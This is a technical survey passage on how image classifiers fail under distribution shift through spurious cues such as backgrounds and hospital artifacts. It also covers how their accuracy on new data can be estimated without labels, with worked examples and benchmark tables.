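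Backgrounds can mislead a network even when every picture is a photograph. A wildlife camera stays in one place, so all its pictures share a background. If a camera facing a tree stump mostly photographs raccoons, a network can learn to label any picture with that stump "raccoon". Sara Beery and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks make many more mistakes on pictures from cameras in new places than on pictures from the places they were trained on.

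In medicine, the cue can be the hospital. John Zech and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A network could identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 86% for predicting pneumonia. The team's pneumonia model reached an AUC of 93% on new X-rays from the same two sources, but about 82% on X-rays from a third hospital.

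Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a similar case. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs in one dataset showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated.

### An example with a stable and an unstable cue

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows ($y=+1$) from camels ($y=-1$) and measures two things in each picture, the animal's shape and the background:

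$$x_{\text{shape}} = y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_{\text{back}} = b\,y + \text{noise}$$

Both noises are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The number $b$ is the strength of the link between background and animal. In the training data $b=1$, because cows stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background is as informative as the shape. The classifier predicts the sign of $x_{\text{shape}} + k\,x_{\text{back}}$, where $k$ is the weight it gives to the background. By the same reasoning as in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian example, its accuracy is

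$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+kb}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}\right)$$

The table gives this accuracy for the training distribution and for three places where the link is different.

| Weight on the background, $k$ | Training distribution, $b=1$ (%) | Link weaker, $b=0.5$ (%) | Link gone, $b=0$ (%) | Link reversed, $b=-0.5$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
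| 1 | 92.1 | 85.6 | 76.0 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 81.4 | 67.3 | 50.0 |

Training picks $k=1$, which has the highest ID accuracy. Compared with ignoring the background, this gains 8 points on the training distribution and loses 20 points where the link reverses. A shortcut lowers accuracy only if the shift weakens the link enough. Accuracy also falls where the background no longer carries any information, but where the link is half as strong, a classifier that uses the background still does better than one that ignores it.

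The example can also produce the positive trend that Miller and colleagues found. Suppose a better network detects shapes more clearly, so that $x_{\text{shape}} = 2y + \text{noise}$. Its best weight on the training distribution is $k=0.5$, which gives 98.7% accuracy on that distribution and 94.1% where the link reverses, compared with 92.1% and 63.8% for the weaker network. ID and OOD accuracy rise together across these two networks, even though using the background lowers the OOD accuracy of both. The better network would score 97.7% on the reversed data if it ignored the background.

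### Models that only look alike

Two rows of the table have the same ID accuracy of 91.0%, but where the link reverses, one classifier gets 74.9% right and the other only 50%. A developer could not tell from the training distribution which one to prefer. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour's team trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The resulting models had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet but differed much more on some kinds of artificially damaged pictures.

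The difference can be far larger on Camelyon17, a dataset of small pictures cut from slides of lymph node tissue, where models must decide whether each picture shows a tumor. The slides come from five hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently, and the test uses a hospital that supplied no training slides. Miller and colleagues found that models with an ID accuracy of about 95% ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Half the pictures show tumors, so the worst of these models did no better than guessing. According to Delzer and Bender, networks have classified tissue as cancerous from a laboratory's staining pattern instead of signs of disease. A model that does this could score well at the training hospitals and fail at a new one.

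Underspecification makes in-distribution (ID) accuracy a poor predictor of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but it doesn't make higher ID accuracy go with lower OOD accuracy. For that to happen, the models that are most accurate at the hospitals in the training data would have to be less accurate than other models at the new hospital.

### How a comparison of models can hide a reversal

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found an inverse relationship on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the benchmark's makers had trained from different random seeds and froze their features. They then retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all the networks, the classifiers with higher accuracy at the hospitals used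 in training had lower accuracy at the new hospital. Most of the variation came from the number of passes.

The ID accuracies of these classifiers were very close together, so the team also trained more varied ones. They trained 24 classifiers at a time on the same frozen features $h$ and added a penalty for relying on the same features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

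The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ shows which features classifier $i$ is most sensitive to. The product of two classifiers' gradients is large when both respond to the same features, so penalizing it encourages them to use different features. Among these classifiers, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy increased with in-distribution (ID) accuracy up to a peak, then decreased as ID accuracy rose further.

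Teney and colleagues then showed that a study could easily miss this reversal. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for exactly ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the reversal disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. Choosing each model by its ID accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, also hides the reversal, because it discards every model with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy.

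They found reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. For each training run, they compared the pass through the training data that had the highest ID accuracy with the pass that had the highest OOD accuracy, and pointed to the trade-off between the two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random fluctuation alone would produce some trade-off when one pass is chosen for its ID accuracy and the other for its OOD accuracy. They also found a trade-off between training methods, which is harder to attribute to random fluctuation.

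The main counterevidence comes from Florian Wenzel and colleagues at Amazon, who in 2022 fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. ID and OOD accuracy tended to rise together, but the relation depended heavily on the datasets. Teney and colleagues sort the results into four patterns and explain each.

| Pattern across models | Example of training and test pictures | Explanation |
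|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | Clip art, then sketches | Mild shift |
| Similar ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy | Sketches, then photographs | Underspecification |
| Low OOD accuracy for every model | Infographics, then doodles | Shift too severe for anything to transfer |
| No clear trend | One wildlife camera, then another | Underspecification, with more varied ID accuracy |

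The table has no falling line, which would show accuracy on other data dropping as accuracy on the training distribution rose. Wenzel and colleagues wrote that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". Their networks differed in design, data augmentation and other choices, but different designs trained in the usual way often learn the same cues. The study is good evidence that reversals are uncommon among the models a developer would normally compare, but weaker evidence about models that nobody trained or that a selection rule discarded.

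Teney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. On Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task have exceeded both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy that Teney and colleagues measured, so the trade-off there is not a fixed limit.

### Memorizing wrong labels

A shortcut in the training data isn't always enough to cause a reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found one when networks also memorized wrong labels. They used Colored MNIST, in which a network judges whether a handwritten digit is below 5 and the digit's color partly predicts the answer. They changed a share of the training labels at random and trained each network until it made no mistakes on its training set. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link between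 color and label. Across networks, ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy when many were.

They repeated the experiment with satellite pictures in which the region was linked to the label, using more than 400 networks and a label noise rate of 0.5. Higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy elsewhere only among networks that had memorized all the noisy labels. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. The trend was weaker but still positive when the team stopped training early or otherwise kept the networks from memorizing everything.

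To memorize a mislabeled picture, such as a harbor labeled as an airport, a network has to use irrelevant details of that picture, because nothing about harbors would help it produce that label. Sanyal and colleagues call these details nuisance features. Each one has little effect on familiar data, but if a shift moves many of them in a direction that opposes the classifier's weights, the small effects add up.

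They prove this for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses $n$ nuisance features, each with a weight of size $\tau$, and the shift moves each feature by $\gamma$ on average against its weight, with random variation $\sigma$. If no picture has a score higher than $C$, the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with probability at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2\tau^2}$$

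(This assumes equal weights and $n\tau\gamma \ge C$.) In an invented example, $\tau=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=5$. With 100 nuisance features, the classifier's scores drop by 5 on average, which just cancels the highest score, so the bound guarantees nothing. With 200 features, the average drop is 10 and $\Gamma$ is 6.25, so at least 99.8% of these answers become wrong.

More data can make this worse. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger training set contains more of them to memorize, so the classifier uses more nuisance features. In the team's simulations with wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

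The proof depends on a shift that works against the classifier's weights. Miller and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between accuracy on the two distributions because they assumed a shift in a random direction, whose small effects mostly cancel. Sanyal and colleagues argue that exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Their experiments support them for heavily mislabeled data, but this is less of a concern for a developer who checks the labels or stops training early.

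### Searching for test examples on which better models do worse

A test set can show a positive trend overall and still contain many examples on which the trend is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find them. For each dataset, they

1. trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the same training data and measured their ID accuracy,
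2. recorded which OOD examples each model got right,
3. used 60% of the models to search for a subset of a given size on which higher ID accuracy went with lower accuracy,
4. used another 20% to choose the best version of the search, and the last 20% to measure the correlation they report.

Trying every subset is impossible, so they give each example $j$ a number $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjust these numbers gradually to minimize

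$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset's size close to the target $S$.

For each test set, the next table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, as reported by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues. The rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few unusual models can't dominate it. The last column covers a subset of the same size, made up of the examples that the most models got wrong.

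| Test set | All examples | Share in the subset | Subset | Subset, rank correlation | Hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments (text) | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (photographs from another dataset) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
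| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita (a new wildlife camera) | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Random subsets of these sizes had correlations of 0.79 to 0.99, about the same as the full test sets. The reversal on the X-rays is convincing because it also appears in the rank correlation and is even stronger in smaller subsets. With 30,000 X-rays, both correlations are −0.99. On PACS and at hospital 5 of Camelyon17, the rank correlation is positive, so the reversal there seems to come from a few unusual models.

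The full Camelyon17 sets have correlations of 0.99 and 0.80, although Miller and colleagues found almost no relation among good models. Both results can be true because a collection that includes very weak models will show a strong overall trend even if the good models are scattered. At hospital 5, the rank correlation for the full set is only 0.48.

### What a selected subset can prove

For almost any two models, we can find a large subset of the test pictures on which the weaker model beats the stronger one, whether or not either relies on a shortcut. The size of such a subset therefore isn't impressive by itself. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 pictures right, another gets 70, and 50 of their correct answers are shared. Then only the weaker model gets 10 of the pictures right, and only the stronger model gets another 20 right. If we remove 11 of those 20, the weaker model wins by 60 to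 59 on the remaining 89 pictures.

The reversal also appeared in the held-out models, which should not have happened if the search had only exploited chance differences between the models it used. So there are real groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse. The team divided the models at random, so the held-out models resemble the others. On the X-rays, however, the reversal persisted, with a different strength, when the held-out models came from separate families of designs.

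A real reversal could still have a cause other than a shortcut, such as wrong test labels. A good model that gives the true answer is then marked wrong, while a weak model that guesses sometimes matches the wrong label. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that OODSelect doesn't simply find hard or mislabeled examples, because the correlation on the hardest examples was close to zero. This is weak evidence for the smallest subsets, because we would expect a correlation of exactly zero if every model got every example wrong. The hardest examples also showed a reversal at some larger subset sizes, with correlations of −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 for 500 tissue pictures from hospital 5.

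Among image-text models that were not trained on the datasets, those with higher ID accuracy also did better on the selected examples, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. If wrong labels caused the reversal, the better image-text models should have done worse on these examples too. This suggests that the reversal depends on what the other models learned from their training data, as one would expect if they had learned a shortcut.

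It is much less clear what the shortcuts are. A condition listed as "Pleural Other" was present in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all of them, a modest difference. The team also asked language models how the selected pictures differed from the rest, but got inconsistent answers. In the published version, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive trend "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples. In an earlier version, they wrote that it often is.

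The model with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy is still the better choice for someone who will use it on the whole test distribution. A clinic that mostly sees patients like those in the subset might be better off with another model, but the correlation doesn't show how much accuracy the clinic would gain. The correlation can be near −1 even when accuracy on the subset falls only slightly as ID accuracy rises, if the decline is consistent enough.

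### Why methods that ignore unstable cues seldom beat ordinary training

Researchers have proposed many training methods that are supposed to ignore unstable cues. Most of them use training data from several domains, such as hospitals, camera locations or styles of drawing. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features $g$ on which one final classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training domain $e$:

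$$\min_{g,w}\sum_e \epsilon_e(w\circ g) \quad\text{such that}\quad w \text{ minimizes } \epsilon_e(w'\circ g) \text{ over } w' \text{ for every } e$$

Here $\epsilon_e$ is the error in domain $e$. In the example with cows and camels, suppose the link between animal and background has strength 1 in one country and 0.6 in another. The best weight on the background is then 1 in the first country and 0.6 in the second, so no classifier that uses both cues is best in both countries. If the features contain only the shape, one classifier is best everywhere. IRM should therefore drop the background.

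Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared IRM and similar methods with ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM) because it minimizes the average error on the training data. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM. Each test uses a domain left out of training. When they implemented ERM carefully, it matched the best results on all the datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) argues that most of the gains reported in earlier papers came from inconsistent testing.

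Choosing a method's settings is part of the difficulty, because a developer who picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains will pick those that rely most on the shortcut. In the table for cows and camels, a model that ignores the background scores 8 points lower on such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

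The training domains may also contain too little information. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang prove that a method needs enough training domains to reach a low error in a new one. The choice of domains matters too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested several methods on versions of Colored MNIST. The methods failed where the link between color and label was reversed, and adding another domain with the usual link didn't help. When the researchers added one with the reversed link, accuracy on the difficult domain came close to accuracy on the others.

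Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the problem lies in the benchmarks. If the shortcut still works in the test domain, a method that ignores it gives up useful information, so ERM should be more accurate. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that the positive trend disappears when these conditions hold. Under the condition in an earlier paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the link must reverse or become sufficiently weak, which matches the example above. The group still found the positive trend in most of the leading datasets they checked, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing whether a method ignores shortcuts. They recommend looking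 for sudden real-world changes, such as a pandemic, when building new tests.

Results on datasets with strong shortcuts partly support them. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, a dataset of faces. Its method also used a few unlabeled images from the target domain, which the methods tested in DomainBed don't get. Several other methods in the comparison did worse than ERM, so using a suitable benchmark doesn't guarantee that these methods will beat it.

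On DomainBed's datasets, a method's advantage over ERM can depend on how much of the network the developers train. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a method that beat ERM by 2 to 4 points on three of these datasets when the network's features were frozen. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and tested it on the photographs in PACS, their method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

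Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues give sound advice on how to test methods that target shortcuts. Their argument can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training fails in practice, because they select the benchmarks on which ordinary training has trouble. A positive trend also doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of harmful shortcuts. In the cow and camel example, the network that is more accurate on the training distribution is also more accurate when the link between animal and background reverses.

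Even a correction method that works on the right benchmark may be hard to use. Delzer and Bender note that many such methods need labels that show which training pictures contain the misleading cue, and developers rarely have them. If nearly every cow in the data stands on grass, there are also too few pictures of cows in other settings to tune a method reliably.

### Misleading details in questions for image-text models

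For models trained on web images, the usual benchmarks may be too easy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes CLIP's high zero-shot accuracy on them and suggests that its training data may have included some of the test pictures. Web-trained models have no small training set that researchers could search for shortcuts, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's mistakes instead.

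Researchers collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions about pictures, all of which GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these down to 194 mistakes that seemed to come from a misleading detail, such as an umbrella that makes a model answer "rainy" although the sun is shining. For each mistake, the researchers generated ten pictures with the detail and ten without it. They kept a question if the detail lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. This left 124 questions, which they used to test 15 models available in 2025.

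| Model | Original pictures (%) | Generated pictures with the detail (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion parameters) | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original pictures. As with ImageNet-A, this is partly because of how the questions were selected. The scores of o3 and Claude on the generated pictures are better evidence, since neither model was used to select the questions. Both models still scored 35 to 41 points lower than on ordinary questions, though those questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

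Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on the original pictures from 16% to 25%, and warning it about misleading details raised it to 42%. Fine-tuning worked better. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the misleading details and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had apparently learned something general about looking at the whole scene, although the test included only about 25 of the 124 details. Its overall performance fell by 14 points, which suggests that the same shortcuts had often led it to the right answer.

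## Can failure under shift be predicted without labelled test data?

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that is right on 80% of held-out X-rays from the hospitals in its training data. The buyer has thousands of its own unlabeled X-rays and wants to know how accurate the classifier will be on them. The trend line of ordinary models doesn't help, because drawing it requires labeled target pictures. Most estimation methods instead use the trained model, some labeled source pictures held out of training, and the unlabeled target pictures.

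### Confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. A model is calibrated if it correctly classifies 70% of the pictures on which it is 70% confident, and likewise at every other confidence level. If a model is calibrated on the target pictures, its average confidence on them equals its accuracy.

Networks are usually too confident on shifted data, even after calibration on the source data. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested ways to predict the accuracy of 12 ImageNet models on six natural shifts. Assuming that each model kept its ImageNet accuracy gave an average error of 23 percentage points, and using its average confidence as the prediction gave 9.2. Their own method, which assumes that accuracy drops by as much as average confidence does, was off by 7.2 points, or by 5.0 if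 they first fitted the relation between the two drops on artificially damaged pictures.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count low-confidence pictures instead of averaging. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error on held-out source pictures.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source pictures below it equals this error.
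3. Take the share of target pictures below the same threshold as the estimated target error.

In an example with invented numbers, the hospital's classifier gets 200 of 1,000 source X-rays wrong. ATC sets its threshold at 0.62 because 200 of the 1,000 have a confidence below that. Among 1,000 of the hospital's own X-rays, 350 fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 65%. If average confidence is 88% on the source and 79% on the target, the average confidence method estimates an accuracy of 79%. The difference of confidences method subtracts the 9-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy of 80%, which gives 71%.

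ATC assumes only that, when the data change, the number of pictures below the threshold still equals the number that the model gets wrong. They don't have to be the same pictures. The table gives average errors in percentage points, after Garg and colleagues calibrated each model on source pictures.

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
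| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite pictures, later years | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC did best on every row, but its error nearly tripled when the target contained kinds of animal that were absent from training.

Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works in a simple example with a spurious correlation. One feature always indicates the right class, and another usually does. The model is less confident when the two conflict, and every picture below the confidence threshold has this conflict. If such pictures become twice as common in the target data, the model's error and the share of pictures below the threshold both double. The proof assumes that the reliable feature's distribution within each class stays the same.

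### Distance between datasets

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, estimate accuracy from how far the target's features are from the source's. They run the classifier on both datasets and calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in its second-to-last layer. The Fréchet distance between the datasets is

$$\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2+\text{tr}\big(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_s\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

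To learn how distance relates to accuracy, they made more than a thousand artificial datasets from one labeled set. For each, they replaced the backgrounds and applied three random changes, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The images kept their labels, so they could measure the classifier's accuracy on each one. Accuracy fell as distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. They then fitted a line to these results, and a small neural network that used the means and covariances as well as the distance.

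| Real test set | True accuracy (%) | Line (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| PASCAL VOC | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The line's accuracy prediction for Caltech was almost 14 points too low because distance from the training data doesn't show whether new pictures are easier or harder to classify. Caltech's pictures are far from the cluttered training pictures, but they are easy to classify because they show one clear object on a plain background.

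The method also assumes that the artificial datasets resemble the real target. Guillory and colleagues tested this by fitting several distance measures to predict accuracy on some kinds of artificial damage. On other kinds of damage, the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy to within 3.9 points on average, and no other method they tried did better. On natural shifts, none of the distance measures predicted accuracy better than average confidence did.

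### Agreement between models

Two models agree on a picture if they give it the same class, and checking this takes no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when networks' source and target accuracies lie on a line on the probit scale, the agreement rates of pairs of networks do too, and the two lines nearly coincide. They had no explanation for this. It suggests a way to find the accuracy line without target labels:

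1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the source and on the target.
2. Fit a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale.
3. Put each network's source accuracy into the formula for that line.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. An ImageNet accuracy of 76% is 0.706 on the probit scale, so the formula gives 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412. This corresponds to 66% accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with 64% from the true accuracy line.

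A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had an average error of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 1.1 for ATC. On CIFAR-10.1 the two were about equal. The method needs several models, but these can be snapshots of one network saved during training, which gave an error of 3.6 points on ImageNetV2. It works only for neural networks, because the agreement line differs from the accuracy line for random forests and other older methods.

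The main advantage of using agreement rates is that users can check whether the estimate is reliable. On the tumor images of Camelyon17, models' accuracies on the original and shifted data don't fall on a line, and their agreement rates didn't either (R² of 0.23). This would tell a user not to trust the estimate, which was off by 5.5 points. ATC has no such check, and its estimate was off by 11.9 points.

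### Why no method can work for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that labeled source data and unlabeled target data are enough to determine a classifier's target accuracy only under an assumption about the shift that also determines the correct target labels. This complements the impossibility theorems for learning, since even measuring accuracy without target labels requires an assumption.

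They give an example in which a user knows that the shift is either label shift or covariate shift, but not which. A version with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Half of the source patients are ill. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and the classifier predicts "ill" whenever there is a shadow. Its accuracy on the source patients is 80%. At the new hospital, 84% of X-rays have a shadow, compared with 60% at the source.

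- Under label shift, more patients are ill. The share that produces 84% shadows is 90%, and accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%.
- Under covariate shift, an X-ray with a shadow still has a 75% chance of coming from an ill patient, and one without a shadow has an 87.5% chance of coming from a healthy one. Accuracy is 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%.

The hospital's data are identical in both cases, so any method that gives the right answer in one is 11 points off in the other.

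The agreement check has the same limitation. When "cat" and "dog" swap meanings, every pair of networks still agrees exactly as often as before, so the agreement rates lie exactly on a line and the check predicts no loss of accuracy.

### A comparison on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted test sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each test set, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. This correlation is 1 if the method ranks the models correctly, even if all its accuracy estimates are 20 points too high.

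Averaged over the test sets, the published correlations of the four best methods are 0.68 for ATC, 0.67 for agreement, 0.59 for COTT and 0.51 for neighborhood invariance. COTT compares the classes a model predicts on the target data with the mix of true classes in the source data. Neighborhood invariance measures how often a model's prediction stays the same after small changes to the image.

| Test set | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Neighborhood invariance |
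|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | −0.51 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | −0.19 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.03 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | −0.79 |

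Most earlier papers had tested their methods on artificially damaged images, where nearly all the methods do well. The methods do worst on the last three test sets. For these, the label is spuriously correlated with the background or a person's sex, and each test set contains only one group (waterbirds on land, blond men, or ill women) that breaks the correlation or that models handle badly.

These methods rely on different assumptions, each of which can fail. ATC works only if a model's confidence drops when it makes more mistakes. In CelebA, most blond people in the training pictures are women, and Yu and colleagues note that networks tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Suppose a network makes this mistake on 600 of 1,000 pictures with a confidence of 0.95, and the threshold is 0.62 (invented values). ATC then estimates an accuracy of at least 60%, although the true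 accuracy is at most 40%. Estimates based on agreement between networks can fail in a similar way, because networks that learned the same shortcut give the same wrong answers.

COTT assumes that the mix of classes hardly changes, but each of these three test sets contains only one class. A model that gets every picture right predicts only that class, which is very different from the source mix. A worse model predicts both classes, so its predictions are closer to that mix. This would explain why COTT ranks the models almost in reverse.

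To separate the effect of the shortcut from that of having only one class, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on single classes of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that has no strong spurious correlation. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class. So a single-class test set isn't enough to make these methods fail, and the shortcut is probably the main cause of failure. However, they didn't test COTT, and the lack of a strong spurious correlation isn't the only way PACS differs from the other datasets.

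### Estimators from 2026

If a model's own outputs are misleading, a second model trained on different data might help. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use CLIP as the second model in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. They rescale CLIP's probabilities to match the tested model's typical confidence, then average the two models' probabilities for each picture, giving more weight to the more confident model. A picture scores high if the tested model's answer fits this average. They set a threshold on the score as in ATC.

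The CLIP-based method had an average error of 6.5 points across 18 groups of test sets, compared with 6.7 for COTT and 8.5 for ATC. It did much better than both on natural shifts from CIFAR-10, with an error of 2.1 points against their 12.0. But ATC was more accurate on satellite pictures when it scored them by entropy, and COTT was more accurate on natural shifts from ImageNet. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's probabilities with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still below ATC's, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for only part of the method's accuracy.

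Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, use no target data at all. They take pairs of source pictures that should get similar answers, such as two X-rays of the same patient or two ImageNet pictures of the same class, and pairs chosen from different patients or classes. If $D_{\text{same}}$ and $D_{\text{different}}$ are the average squared differences between the model's outputs within each kind of pair, the score is

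$$1-\frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{different}}}$$

A model with an average squared difference of 0.1 within matching pairs and 0.5 within other pairs scores 0.8. The idea is that a model that relies on irrelevant details, such as the patient's position, will give less consistent answers to matching pictures.

For 44 chest X-ray models, the score's rank correlation with performance was 0.84 to 0.86 on three outside datasets, but only 0.31 on a fourth that covers pneumonia alone. The average was 0.715, against 0.380 for ATC and 0.320 for agreement. However, ranking the models by their performance on labeled source X-rays did slightly better, at 0.727. The correlations were higher for 27 ImageNet models, ranging from 0.91 on artificially damaged images to 0.98 on ObjectNet. They remained between 0.66 and 0.95 after Mahbub and Biswas accounted for ImageNet accuracy.

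STAMP can help a hospital choose between models, but it can't predict how accurate the chosen model will be, because a model's score is the same whether the new X-rays come from an almost identical hospital or from one with a faulty scanner. Inside-Out, another ranking method from 2026, has the same limit if a user applies it to source data only. It examines the connections between a vision transformer's layers, and Mahbub and Biswas report an average rank correlation of 0.77 on three shifted datasets.

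### What a small labeled sample adds

If the hospital labels $n$ of its own X-rays, chosen at random, it can measure the accuracy directly. With a share $\hat a$ of right answers in the sample, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\hat a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}$$

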